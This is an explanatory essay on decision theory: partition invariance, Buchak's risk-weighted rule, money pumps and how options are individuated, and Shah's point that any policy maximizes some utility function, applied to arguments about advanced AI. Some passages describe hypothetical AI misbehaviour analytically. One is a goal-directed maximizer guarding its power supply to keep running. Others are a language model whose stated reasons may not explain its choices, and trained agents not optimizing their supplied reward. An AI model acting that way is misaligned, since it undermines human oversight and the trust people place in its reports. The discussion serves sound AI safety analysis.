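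The standard illustration, which Stern also uses, comes from the statistician R. A. Fisher's hypothesis that a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Suppose that smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, and that the chance of cancer is 0.5 given that a person smokes, 0.1 given that she doesn't, and 0.2 overall. Then V is 1 − 5 = −4 for smoking and −1 for abstaining, so by Jeffrey's rule she should abstain, although abstaining can't change her genes. In *causal decision theory*, only what an act would bring about counts. The chance of cancer is then 0.2 either way, and smoking has the higher value, −1 against −2.

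The philosopher David Lewis built causation into the states. His formula is

U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A and K)

where each K is a *dependency hypothesis*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines this as a maximally specific proposition about how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend causally on her present acts. Joyce objects that causal decision theory in its usual forms works only for problems posed in just the right way, a limitation that Lewis was willing to accept. In Stern's restatement, the trouble is that human beings can't even entertain hypotheses this detailed, let alone assign them probabilities.

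Joyce's repair keeps Jeffrey's formula but replaces P(S | A) with P_A(S), the probability of S on the supposition that the agent were to do A. (Lewis called this operation *imaging*.) Joyce uses the same probabilities to average the finer outcomes within each coarse one. The proof of invariance still works, so it doesn't matter whether the smoker treats cancer as one outcome or distinguishes early from late cancer. He also maintains that any partition-invariant theory of utility must have this form. If he is right, we can defend averaging utilities without money pumps, but the argument will persuade only those who already accept that a decision rule has to be partition invariant.

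Stern defends Lewis by making the hypotheses smaller. In his version, each K is a causal diagram of a few chosen variables, together with a set of chances that fits the diagram. The smoker's diagram needs only the gene, smoking and cancer. The gene may work by changing what people like to eat, but she can leave that out because her simple diagram stands for all the more detailed ones that are compatible with it. She can omit anything except a common cause of two variables she has included. Stern models her choice as an intervention from outside the diagram, which cuts the link between the gene and her smoking.

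Why not use a partition-invariant rule as well? Stern's main target here is a formula from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which weights outcomes by their probability given an intervention. Suppose that an agent is sure that her act has no effect on some factor x, but is undecided between two hypotheses about the chances:

| | Chance of x | Chance of the act | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
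| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Even mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.28 |

The act and x are independent under each hypothesis, since the chance of both is the product of their separate chances. They are dependent in the mixture, because the probability of x given the act is 0.28 / 0.5 = 0.56. Pearl's formula could therefore reward the agent for "promoting" something she knows she can't affect.

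This is less of a problem for Joyce, since imaging leaves the probability of x at 0.5 if the act has no influence on it. Stern's own proposal has a drawback too, because the agent must believe that she has left out no common cause, and he concedes that people often can't be sure of that. The homeowner in Houston had the same difficulty with her house and her job.

### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

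Partition invariance is a real restriction, and a well-known rival to expected utility theory lacks it. The rival comes from the philosopher Lara Buchak, who wanted to make room for the choices that most people make in the Allais problem, which had also caught out Savage:

- A: a million dollars for certain
- B: an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing
- C: a 10% chance of five million, otherwise nothing
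- D: an 11% chance of a million, otherwise nothing

Most people prefer A to B, and many of them also prefer C to D. No utilities for the three amounts of money can produce both preferences. If winning no money has a utility of zero, the first preference requires 0.11 · u(1 million) to be greater than 0.10 · u(5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller.

Buchak's rule lists the outcomes of a gamble from worst to best. It starts with the utility of the worst and adds each improvement in turn, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

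REU = u₁ + r(p₂) · (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) · (u₃ − u₂) + …

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's running example is r(p) = p², which makes a gamble's value the expected utility of the worse of two independent tries at it. If the three amounts have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, A has a value of 1 and B 0.9901, while C has a value of 0.02 and D 0.0121, which matches the usual preferences for A over B and C over D.

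But now split the million in two again. By this rule M is worth 8 + (½)² · 4 = 9. A coin toss between M and a certain 9 should then be worth 9, since both sides of the coin are worth 9. With the two ways M can turn out listed separately, the gamble yields 8 with probability ¼, 9 with probability ½ and 12 with probability ¼, and its value is

8 + (¾)² · 1 + (¼)² · 3 = 8.75

Someone offered a certain 8.9 instead should decline it under the coarse description and accept it under the fine one. Expected utility is 9.5 under both descriptions. There is no standard correction, because merging outcomes can also lower the value. In an example from Thoma and Weisberg, three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 have a value of 5/9, but merging the lower two reduces it to 4/9.

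Buchak accepts that her rule is only for final outcomes, whose value to the agent doesn't depend on anything further. Thoma and Weisberg therefore tested it on a version of Allais's problem in which no amount of money is final. They replaced each amount with a bell curve centered on its utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2, to represent the ways in which the rest of life might go:

| Gamble | Score with money as the final outcome | Score with money as a spread of outcomes |
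|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.887 |
| B | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| C | 0.02 | −0.073 |
| D | 0.0121 | −0.079 |

B now beats A. A was appealing because it involved no risk, but at this level of detail every option involves risk. Thoma and Weisberg also tried r(p) = pˣ for values of x from 1 to 10, and found none that restored the usual pattern. The pattern does return if the standard deviation is 0.1 and x is between 2.05 and almost 2.9. But with a spread that narrow, a person has to be sure, to more than twenty decimal places, that the million will give her a better life than she could expect without it.

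### Replies on Buchak's behalf

In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) questions the symmetrical curves. She argues that a million dollars makes the worst possibilities much less likely, so its curve should have a high peak and a long tail on the left, while the curve for winning nothing should have its tail on the right. She also lowers the utility of five million from 2 to 1.3. With these changes and r(p) = p², the usual preferences return at a spread she gives as 0.17.

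That figure makes her curves look wider than they are. It is the scale parameter of a skewed curve, and the standard deviation is only about 0.106, close to the 0.1 that she agrees is implausibly small. The chance that life with the million turns out no better than the average life without it is still only about one in three million. The chance of a ruinous illness in any given year is much higher than that.

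Buchak also replies that Allais's problem is a thought experiment, which people should take at face value. A person who is asked whether to divert a runaway trolley isn't supposed to answer that he would jump onto the tracks himself. Likewise, the million stands in for something valuable for its own sake. In support, she points out that people who choose A usually say it risks nothing, and that experimenters have found the same pattern with health outcomes in place of money.

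This is a good defense of the reasoning behind the Allais choices, but it makes the rule less useful. Real choices always involve background risk, and even a person who is certain to be cured doesn't know how the rest of her life will go. According to Thoma and Weisberg, Buchak holds that, under plausible assumptions, her rule and expected utility theory recommend nearly the same choices once outcomes are fully described. People who prefer a safe million in real life would then be making a mistake by her standards as well.

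A bolder solution would be to let the agent decide where outcomes end. Thoma and Weisberg attribute this idea to the philosopher Edward McClennen, who held that an agent has to set a horizon somewhere and ignore the details of whatever lies beyond it. They object that the agent will care about those details on other occasions, such as when comparing interest rates, so what she ultimately values would have to change with the question. Applying this idea to a trained network is also difficult because, unless the network sets such horizons itself, the person studying it has to set them, and under Buchak's rule that choice will affect the result.

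Buchak considers her rule's need for more facts a merit, because those facts are what ultimately matter to the agent. That may be true for the agent, but an outside observer rarely has the facts and is better off with a rule that can work with rough averages.

### What invariance leaves open

Even so, the observer can use partition invariance to calculate coarse values from fine ones, but she can't recover the fine values from a coarse one. A million dollars worth 10 on average could be worth 8 in some circumstances and 12 in others, or 0 and 20, or exactly 10 in all of them. She also can't learn from the formula which differences matter to the agent.

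The delivery robot with two doors is an example. It ended each trip with four units of charge, when the other door would have left it with five. One observer might set utility equal to the final charge, plus a bonus of 2 for using the front door after the northern road or the back door after the southern one. The robot's choices are then worth 6 each, and the alternatives 5. Another observer might leave out the bonus and conclude that the robot wastes a unit of charge on every trip.

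Both observers can use Jeffrey's formula correctly. The first can even describe the outcome after the northern road as "front door, four units", as long as she gives it its conditional expected value of 6. Regrouping the outcomes changes neither observer's answer. They disagree about whether the road makes a difference to what the robot values, and Jeffrey's formula has no bearing on that.

So invariance protects a calculation only after someone has settled which distinctions affect value. A person deciding about her own million can settle this by reflection, at least roughly. She may know how much she wants the money without listing everything that could happen to it, and Jeffrey's theory lets her use that attitude directly. With the robot, the observer has to supply the values or find evidence for them inside the network.

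### The agent's own propositions

Jeffrey's theory offers a principled rule for choosing the space, which is to include the distinctions the agent makes. The version he developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker has no separate list of outcomes. The agent ranks propositions by which she would rather learn to be true. The propositions form an *algebra*, which means that if it contains two propositions, it also contains their negations, the proposition that both are true, and the proposition that at least one is true.

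The central axiom is called *averaging*. If X and Y can't both be true and the agent prefers X to Y, then "X or Y" must rank between them. Another axiom, *impartiality*, allows an observer to compare probabilities. Suppose X and Y are each worth 10, and Z is worth 0 and is incompatible with each of them. If X and Z each have a probability of 0.3, "X or Z" is worth 5. If Y has a probability of only 0.1, "Y or Z" is worth 2.5. An agent who prefers "X or Z" to "Y or Z" therefore considers X more probable than Y. Bolker proved in 1966 that preferences that satisfy these axioms and some technical conditions fit Jeffrey's formula for at least one pair of probability and utility functions.

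Every proposition in Bolker's algebra can be divided into finer ones. The theory can therefore work without a final level of description, provided that the agent has consistent preferences at every level.

*Subjective naturalism* provides a further argument for this framework. It treats an agent as part of the physical world and sets two requirements for a theory of her choices. *Richness* requires the theory to include every proposition she can consider, including those about herself. Savage separates acts from states, so his agent has no probability for "I will take the short road". In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, this is a proposition like any other. *Austerity* requires the theory to leave out whatever she regards as impossible. Savage's cook had to rank an act that makes a good omelet out of a rotten egg, but Jeffrey and Bolker's algebra need not include such an act.

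Both demands are reasonable for a theory of an agent's own point of view. But a rich algebra weakens coherence arguments. If it contains "I flash my lamp", we can count the robot's flashes as coherent, just as we can when the outcome space includes the robot's actions.

Preferences over propositions also reveal less about beliefs than one might hope. Suppose that G and its negation are equally probable and have utilities of 1 and −1, and that nothing is better than G or worse than its negation. Bolker's *uniqueness theorem* gives the other pairs of functions that produce exactly the same ranking:

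new probability of X = P(X) · (1 + c · V(X))

new utility of X = V(X) · (1 + c) / (1 + c · V(X))

Here a proposition that is certain to be true has a utility of zero, and c is any number that keeps 1 + c · V(X) safely above zero for every X. With c = 0.5, G has a probability of 0.75 and a utility of 1, and its negation has a probability of 0.25 and a utility of −3. The average utility is still zero, and every preference is unchanged. Other values of c can give G any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

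Joyce isn't much troubled by this. He calls other theories' methods for obtaining unique probabilities "mostly smoke and mirrors", because they depend on implausible devices such as Savage's constant acts. He also denies that an agent has only the beliefs her preferences reveal, since a Buddhist who had extinguished every desire could still think some events unlikely. His solution is to add a separate ranking of propositions by the agent's confidence in them, with its own axioms. Under suitable conditions, this ranking and the agent's preference ranking together determine a single probability function.

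That is convincing for people, who can report which of two events they think more likely. For a trained network, an observer needs evidence about its confidence as well as its choices. She also needs to know which propositions the network distinguishes, if any. If she lists them herself, she is still choosing an outcome space.

### Do other theories escape?

One might conclude that probabilities and utilities are at fault. Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett (2023), in *Conviction Narrative Theory*, offer an alternative on which people facing radical uncertainty choose by using narratives to make sense of their situation, imagining where each option would lead, and responding emotionally to the futures they imagine.

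The philosopher Daniel Greco replies in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem* (2023) that small worlds are no reason to switch. He accuses the theory's proponents of a double standard, because they fault probabilistic approaches for failing on grand-world problems but praise their own theory for how it handles small-world ones. Judged by the same standard, he argues, neither approach is clearly better.

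The charge is plausible, because a story about next year also leaves out most of what could happen, and someone has to decide what to include. But Greco is defending probabilistic decision theory only against a rival. A coherence argument about a trained network has to do more, because it is supposed to yield a prediction about behavior. The person making that prediction has to choose a small world, and it doesn't help her that other theories of choice would have required the same.

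## A traveller who goes round in circles: money pumps and the description of options

The philosopher John Broome invented a traveller called Maurice for his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. Maurice has a holiday to fill, and he chooses differently depending on which two plans are on offer:

| Offer | Maurice's choice | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home | Sightseeing bores him |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Mountaineering frightens him |
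| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering | Staying at home would be cowardly |

If each plan is a single outcome, these choices require u(home) > u(Rome) > u(mountaineering) > u(home), which is impossible. But Maurice has a sensible answer, as Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, explains. Someone who turns down the mountains for Rome is cultured, while someone who turns them down for his own sofa is a coward. So staying at home after declining Rome is one outcome and staying at home after declining the mountains is another:

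u(home, Rome declined) > u(Rome) > u(mountaineering) > u(home, mountains declined)

Maurice still makes the same three choices, but they no longer form a cycle, and utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit them. Philosophers use the term *fine individuation* for counting two options as different outcomes because of a further detail, such as what the person turned down to get them. This also worked for the delivery robot with two doors, but Maurice, unlike the robot, can explain why the detail matters to him.

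### A cure for every cycle

But people with much worse reasons can give the same answer. Filipović describes an investor, Herb, who cares only about his returns. He picks Fiat shares over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. Herb can say that "Fiat next to Renault" and "Fiat next to Volkswagen" are different outcomes, and his cycle disappears too.

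In fact, there is a recipe for removing any cycle. Label every option with the alternative on offer. Three options then yield six labelled outcomes, and each of the six can occur in only one choice between two options. Assign a utility of 1 to whichever outcome the agent picks in that choice and 0 to the other. Any pattern of choices between pairs now maximizes utility, because no outcome ever appears in two comparisons and so no chain can form. (Shah's construction does the same for whole policies.)

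Broome used this point against followers of David Hume, who thought that no preference is irrational by itself. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he separates extreme Humeans, who add no other requirement, from moderate ones, who hold that some combinations of preferences are irrational. If every detail can distinguish outcomes, he argues, the moderates can't rule out any pattern of choices. They must either become extreme or admit that some individual preferences are irrational.

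Coherence arguments about AI start from something like the moderate position. They assume only that an AI system's wants will be consistent with each other, whatever those wants are. So anyone who uses these arguments faces a version of Broome's dilemma. If we may distinguish outcomes by any detail, the prediction that an advanced system will be coherent excludes no behavior. If we may use only some details, what the prediction excludes depends on which ones, and the axioms don't determine those.

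In *Rational preference* (1996), the philosopher James Dreier tries to defend the moderates. He hopes that decision theory can serve as a Humean account of practical rationality. He distinguishes preferences a person could act on from *non-practical* ones, which concern choices nobody could ever face. Maurice's preference between "home, Rome declined" and mountaineering is non-practical, because once someone offers him mountaineering, he can stay at home only by declining it.

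So no choice between two plans could reveal a cycle among Maurice's labelled outcomes. To find one, an observer would have to compare outcomes from different offers, and she can't present those outcomes to him together.

### Running the pump

A money pump is meant to provide better evidence, because the agent visibly loses something. Eliezer Yudkowsky's example, from the Arbital essay on coherent decisions that he republished in 2019, involves a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose the customer starts with a slice of mushroom pizza and a dollar:

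| Step | Offer, which the customer accepts | What the customer then has |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | Mushroom, $1.00 |
| 1 | Swap mushroom for pineapple, for one cent | Pineapple, $0.99 |
| 2 | Swap pineapple for onion, free | Onion, $0.99 |
| 3 | Swap onion for mushroom, free | Mushroom, $0.99 |

If we accept several assumptions, the customer seems to have paid a cent to end up with the slice he started with.

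The money pump argument assumes that the mushroom slice at the end is the same outcome as the mushroom slice at the start, although three trades and some time separate them. It also assumes that the customer has no preference about the route, since someone who enjoys haggling could reasonably pay a cent for three rounds of it. The customer's tastes must also stay the same throughout, because there is nothing odd about paying for pineapple and later ceasing to like it.

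Finally, he must value the cent at every step. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with the first published example, from 1955, in which a professor pays a dean $20 for each of three swaps between job contracts and ends up with the original contract and $60 less. But Gustafsson adds that money has no special connection to rationality, and that a person who doesn't prefer having more of it can give it away without being irrational. The payment can be in anything the agent cares about.

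Together, these assumptions amount to an outcome space of *final holdings*. An outcome is a topping and a sum of money, more money is better if the topping is the same, and nothing else counts. These outcomes are rather coarse world states. If the outcomes are histories instead, the four rows of the table can have utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each trade then leaves the customer better off, so he has not been money-pumped.

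For pizza, final holdings are clearly the better choice. We know a lot about people who buy pizza, and hardly any of them would pay to go round in a circle. The pump is convincing because the reader supplies this knowledge without noticing. With an unfamiliar trained network, the reader has no such knowledge to supply. (Yudkowsky has since argued that training itself would get rid of preferences for circular routes.)

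### Paying to be left alone

Like the fruit trader, the pizza customer could escape the pump by looking ahead. Gustafsson therefore uses a different pump, developed with the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, that works on an agent with foresight.

Suppose a travel agent tells Maurice that she will make him three offers, one after another, and that he can accept at most one. First, he can pay her $20 to leave him alone, and stay at home. If he refuses, she will offer him Rome, and if he refuses that too, mountaineering. If he refuses all three, he stays at home for free.

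Maurice reasons backward. At the third offer he would choose mountaineering over home, so refusing Rome at the second offer would mean going mountaineering. Since he prefers Rome to mountaineering, he would accept Rome. At the first offer, then, his real choice is between Rome and staying at home with $20 less. If he likes staying at home enough, he knowingly pays for something he could have had for nothing. Gustafsson shows that a longer series of offers can extract more than a million dollars, if small payments never change the agent's preferences between the options.

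This is an impressive result, because it removes the excuse that the agent was merely shortsighted. But it still depends on how we describe the options. Use Maurice's own utilities, and suppose that $20 is worth 0.1 to him:

| What Maurice does | Coarse description | Fine description | Utility of the fine outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays at once | Home, $20 less | Home, not a coward, $20 less | 2.9 |
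| Accepts Rome | Rome | Rome | 2 |
| Accepts mountaineering | Mountaineering | Mountaineering | 1 |
| Refuses everything | Home | Home, a coward | 0 |

In the coarse description, the first row is a worse version of the last. In the fine one, Maurice has paid $20 for the best outcome available, and staying at home for free would have been the worst. Paying to avoid hearing about mountains may itself be cowardly. In that case he will accept Rome instead of paying, and the travel agent will make no money from him.

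Even with a more sophisticated money pump, we still have to decide which differences between options count. Broome, Dreier and Gustafsson each propose a way to decide, but all three had people in mind. Their proposals fare differently when applied to a network that can't give reasons for its choices, or one whose stated reasons may not explain them.

### Differences that justify a preference

Under Broome's rule, which Filipović quotes from *Weighing Goods*, two outcomes are distinct if some difference between them could justify preferring one to the other, and count as a single outcome otherwise. Broome calls such a difference a *justifier*. He also offers a variant that has much the same effect. It lets us divide outcomes as finely as we like, but requires a person to be indifferent between two of them unless there is a justifier.

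For Broome, a justifier has to make an outcome better or worse. Cowardice plausibly does, but being listed next to Volkswagen doesn't make a Fiat share better or worse, so Herb's preferences are still cyclic.

Broome's readers disagree even about Maurice's own case. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, takes the rule to imply that the two ways of staying at home are one outcome, which makes Maurice's preferences cyclical. Filipović takes Broome to say that Maurice has a justifier, provided that staying at home would be cowardly. Filipović's reading seems more likely, since it fits the connection between justifiers and goodness, but it makes Maurice's consistency depend on whether staying at home would be cowardly.

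Filipović makes the case harder by changing Maurice's reason. In this version, Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains if he stayed at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Filipović argues that we can't tell whether feeling silly counts without first deciding whether Maurice's preference is rational, which is what the rule was supposed to help us decide. He suggests that we stop dividing outcomes and accept that transitivity is required in some areas of life and not in others. On that view, someone making a coherence argument would have to show that the network's choices fall in an area where transitivity is required.

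Broome's rule doesn't depend on what the agent says, so an observer can apply it to a silent network by supplying the reasons herself. Suppose she finds that the delivery robot's northern road is wet and that the front door has a porch where a damp parcel can dry. The road then affects how good each door is, and she can count "front door after the northern road" as a separate outcome. If she finds no such difference, she merges the outcomes and concludes that the robot is wasting charge.

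Broome's rule concerns what an agent may reasonably care about, but a coherence argument is supposed to predict what a network will do. If something in the robot responds to the road itself, for no good reason, the robot will carry on as before. It has lost nothing by its own standards, if it has any, so it has no motive to change. Its developers might retrain it to save charge, but then the outcomes that matter are the ones the developers care about.

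### Asking Maurice

Dreier would rely more on the agent's own account of his reasons. In a passage Mamou quotes, he suggests asking Maurice whether he prefers hiking to staying at home because of how the two options are related. If Maurice hasn't noticed that his choices form a cycle, or has noticed and doesn't care, he is irrational after all.

The test relies on the non-practical preferences, which nobody can observe. Maurice has to imagine staying at home without cowardice and compare that with mountaineering. If he would rather stay at home, his preferences run in a line from "home, not a coward" through Rome and mountaineering to "home, a coward". If he would still rather climb, they form a cycle. Transitivity therefore rules out some sets of preferences again, although these include a preference about a choice Maurice can only imagine.

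Mamou replies with another traveller, Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice. She loves skiing, so she picks the mountains over home. She loves Rome even more, so she picks it over the mountains. But going to Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so she picks home over Rome. It is Rome that needs dividing in her case:

u(Rome, mountains declined) > u(mountaineering) > u(home) > u(Rome, home declined)

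As far as we know, she would choose the mountains over home whatever else was on offer, so she fails the test that Maurice passes. Yet her choices make just as much sense as his. Mamou concludes that a person would have to check all the hypothetical comparisons, which is a lot to ask. With three options there are six labelled outcomes and 15 pairs, only three of which correspond to offers that anyone could make. With ten options there are 4,005 pairs, and 45 correspond to possible offers.

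Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but a different description of the options makes sense of hers. An observer who sees only their choices therefore can't tell which option to divide, even if the observer is sure that some finer description will remove the cycle.

Filipović objects instead that the test is too easy to pass. Herb can sincerely say that he would prefer "Fiat next to Renault" to Volkswagen. Adding this hypothetical preference to his strange practical ones makes the whole set transitive but no more reasonable.

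The test can't be applied to a network like the delivery robot's, because the network outputs actions and can't be asked to imagine a choice it will never face. An experimenter could feed it a false record of having come by a different road, but that would only show what it does after a different history. It wouldn't make the network compare outcomes that belong to different offers.

A language model, by contrast, will answer Dreier's question, and may give an explanation as good as Maurice's. But its answer is another output of the policy the observer is trying to explain. The model could have learned how people justify such choices without learning to choose for those reasons. People also misreport their reasons, but Maurice's friends have watched him in many other situations and know whether he minds being called a coward. An observer would have to gather that kind of evidence about a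 language model before relying on its answer.

### Cowardice without the mountains

Gustafsson's rule, which resembles Broome's, is that we should treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He words it this way so that two outcomes count as different when they are too unlike each other for a reasonable person to rank. His application of the rule is more useful for the study of networks than the rule itself.

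He observes that Maurice may reasonably care about cowardice, but not about the fact that the alternative was Rome. So the right label for the first outcome is "home, not a coward". Unlike "home, Rome declined", this is an option a person could choose over mountaineering. Suppose a doctor has ordered Maurice to rest, so nobody could think him a coward for staying in. If Maurice stays at home, his choice fits his explanation. If he still heads for the mountains, he prefers "home, not a coward" to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to "home, not a coward". That is a cycle among options he can face, and the travel agent can take his money. Behavior can therefore reveal a cycle, as long as the observer knows which feature of the situation matters to him.

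This works on a network that can't speak. If an observer suspects that the porch explains the robot's choice of door, she can build a porch over the back door as well and see whether the pattern changes.

If a network can speak, an experimenter can also test the reasons it gives for its choices. Mamou retells an example by the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but takes the small apple over the big one because the host will get whatever is left. Suppose a language model makes these choices and says that it was being polite. The experimenter can tell it that nobody will eat the other apple. If the model still takes the small one, politeness was probably not the reason, or at least not the only one.

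A failed test proves little, because the observer may have picked the wrong feature and can always try another. To conclude that anyone has cyclic preferences, she has to stop trying new features at some point.

Gustafsson argues that the route to an option should not affect how an agent ranks it. Some agents escape his money pumps because they care about sticking to a plan, or about not being pumped, and he argues that such preferences are irrational. By the time the pizza customer reaches the third offer, the free mushroom slice he once had is a *sunk cost*, a loss that nothing he does now can recover, so on this view it should not affect his choice between the slices he can still have. Gustafsson admits that this is a substantive restriction on what people may want and a departure from purely formal decision theory.

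This advice seems sound for a pizza customer, but it is less clear what counts as part of the route. Gustafsson discusses a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. Once the coin has come up heads for Abigail, she prefers to give the treat to Abigail. This looks like a preference about the past, though Gustafsson replies that she cares about fairness, and that getting a treat fairly is a different outcome from getting it unfairly. That seems right, but the coin toss is what makes one outcome fair and the other unfair, and the toss is part of the route. So the description of an outcome may include the past if there is a good reason to include it, and someone has to judge which reasons are good enough.

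AI systems will often have good reasons of this kind. A booking assistant ought to treat a table that a customer reserved yesterday differently from an identical table that nobody has reserved, and its developers would call this reliability. An observer who defined outcomes only by final holdings could easily conclude, wrongly, that the assistant's preferences were cyclic.

Even if Gustafsson is right that rational agents must satisfy the axioms, the argument about AI also needs the claim that advanced systems will satisfy them. *there are no coherence theorems*, a post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, makes this point about the book as a whole. A network's choices might depend on its route indefinitely, even if that is irrational.

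Mamou would say that all these proposals require more of decision theory than it can provide. In his view, the theory always presupposes a description that includes everything the agent cares about, and gives no method for finding one. Maurice can offer the coarse description or the fine one as complete, but not both, and we need a separate theory to decide which to accept. Mamou adds that Jeffrey's partition-invariant formula doesn't help. If Maurice thinks it equally likely that he will be declining Rome or the mountains, the formula makes "home" worth 1.5, the average of 3 and 0. But when he has to choose, he knows which one he is declining, so the average no longer applies.

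This division of labor is reasonable when an adviser's client can tell her what he cares about. For trained networks, though, the conclusion would depend mostly on the separate theory, and Mamou only argues that someone should develop it.

### An agent that can't compare

Thornley's post is mainly about a different problem with the argument, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the outcomes. The problem is with completeness, the axiom that an agent can rank any two options. Thornley imagines someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. She prefers neither, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make her prefer it. If she were indifferent, the extra dollar would have done so. She therefore has a *preferential gap*, and no utility function can represent her preferences.

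Can anyone exploit her? She might trade the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, without going against a preference at either step. Thornley's answer is that she can follow a simple policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up the egg, she keeps the album. If her strict preferences are transitive, and she knows what is coming and plans ahead, the policy protects her from every pump of this kind and never makes her act against a preference. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all rely on completeness, so Thornley concludes that they are in trouble too. (The pump that catches Maurice doesn't rely on it.)

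In his book, Gustafsson replies to a very similar policy, which is to keep to a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. Once the egg is gone, he says, it is a sunk cost, and taking the egg minus a dollar would not be irrational. With that premise and some others, he constructs a pump in which an agent with preferential gaps pays at the first step. But Thornley only needs it to be possible that an advanced system would follow the policy, even if rationality doesn't require it, and Gustafsson's reply doesn't show that such a system wouldn't. Bales reached a compatible conclusion in a different way, by arguing that an agent can violate continuity without facing a sure loss.

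The agent needs a memory to follow this policy, because whether she accepts the egg minus a dollar depends on whether she once had the egg. An observer who records only her holdings will find her inconsistent, while one who records her history may decide that she cares about the route. Thornley's description differs from both, since the agent's preferences are about eggs and albums, and she uses her memory only when those preferences don't settle the choice.

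To choose between these descriptions, an observer has to distinguish a preferential gap from indifference. The observer can do this by improving one option slightly and seeing whether that settles the choice. Savage used a small bonus in much the same way to separate preference from indifference. The observer faces the same difficulty he did, because they must already know what counts as an improvement for the network.

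## A robot that only twitches: any policy maximizes some utility function

Relabeling options can make any pattern of choices between pairs fit a utility function. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the same argument about whole policies in a 2018 post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. One of its examples is a robot that only twitches.

In the simplest version, a random number generator drives the robot's motors. The robot perfectly maximizes some utility function, but it isn't trying to twitch as much as possible and won't guard anything. A robot that was trying to twitch as much as possible might guard its power supply to keep twitching, and Shah agrees that a superintelligent one would be a threat.

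### A point for every twitch

Suppose an observer has the robot's entire policy. She defines

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

and adds up the points over all the steps. The robot earns a point at every step. Nothing can earn more than that, so the robot maximizes U. A policy that acts differently after some history it actually reaches will earn less.

The formula assumes that the policy picks one action after each history. If the robot draws its twitches at random, the observer can give a point to every twitch that has some chance of occurring. The robot then still gets the highest possible score, but so does a robot that always makes the first twitch on the list. Alternatively, she can wait until the twitches have happened and give points only to those. Shah does the latter when he says that if the robot breaks down, it must have been maximizing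 a function that gave a point to breaking at that moment.

Shah adds two more agents: one that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A", and one that follows a fixed table of randomly chosen actions. These two and the twitching robot all maximize expected utility for some utility function, but none of them is goal-directed in the everyday sense. Nobody can exploit them either, because it is hard to say what they would lose. So a system can maximize expected utility without being goal-directed, which contradicts step 5 of the argument about advanced AI.

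Shah argues that even an intelligent system could behave like these agents, because it could contain an excellent model of the world, and of how to change it, that has no effect on what it does. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but says this is a fact about the people who build agents and doesn't follow from the theorems. He also expects that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, since the function would have to be fairly simple. Trained networks generally don't represent a utility function explicitly.

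The construction also affects the common worry that a very capable maximizer with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. Suppose a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and someone mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the mistake is harmless. Shah thinks the worry makes sense for functions that are wrong about some high-level concept, but that these are a very special class.

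### The same idea in reward modeling

Shah didn't claim to have invented the construction, and pointed to a passage in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). Dreier had made much the same point about choices in 1996.

Leike and colleagues wanted to support *reward modeling*, in which a person gives feedback on an agent's behavior, a second model learns from the feedback what the person wants, and the agent trains on the rewards this model assigns. The method can succeed only if some reward function would produce the behavior the person wants. To prove that one exists, they let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended, and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. An agent that maximizes this reward will stay in H, provided that some policy can guarantee staying there.

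Leike and colleagues call this reward function trivial. They then ask whether a reward model could represent it, whether the model could learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalize correctly, and whether an agent trained on it would behave nearly as intended. The existence proof doesn't answer these questions. Shah's construction is nearly the same proof, with H reduced to the histories that one given policy can produce. An observer copies these histories from the existing policy, rather than choosing them as a designer would and hoping to get a policy that produces them.

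They also warn that an agent may not optimize the reward its designers supplied, for instance because training stopped too early or the agent explored too little. An observer therefore can't assume that the training reward is a utility function the finished network maximizes.

### When a twitch ends the episode

David Krueger, a co-author of that paper, noticed that Shah's version needs a small fix. U(h, a) gives a point for agreeing with the policy at a given step, whatever happened earlier. If an episode can end early, an agent may score higher by deviating from the policy once.

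Suppose the robot is lying on a bench and an episode lasts at most six steps. The third twitch in its policy rolls it off the bench and breaks it, which ends the episode. A second robot lies still at the third step, then follows the same policy from its new situation, and none of its later twitches rolls it off.

| Step | Follows the policy | Deviates at step 3, Shah's rule | Deviates at step 3, repaired rule |
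|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, and the episode ends | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 2 |

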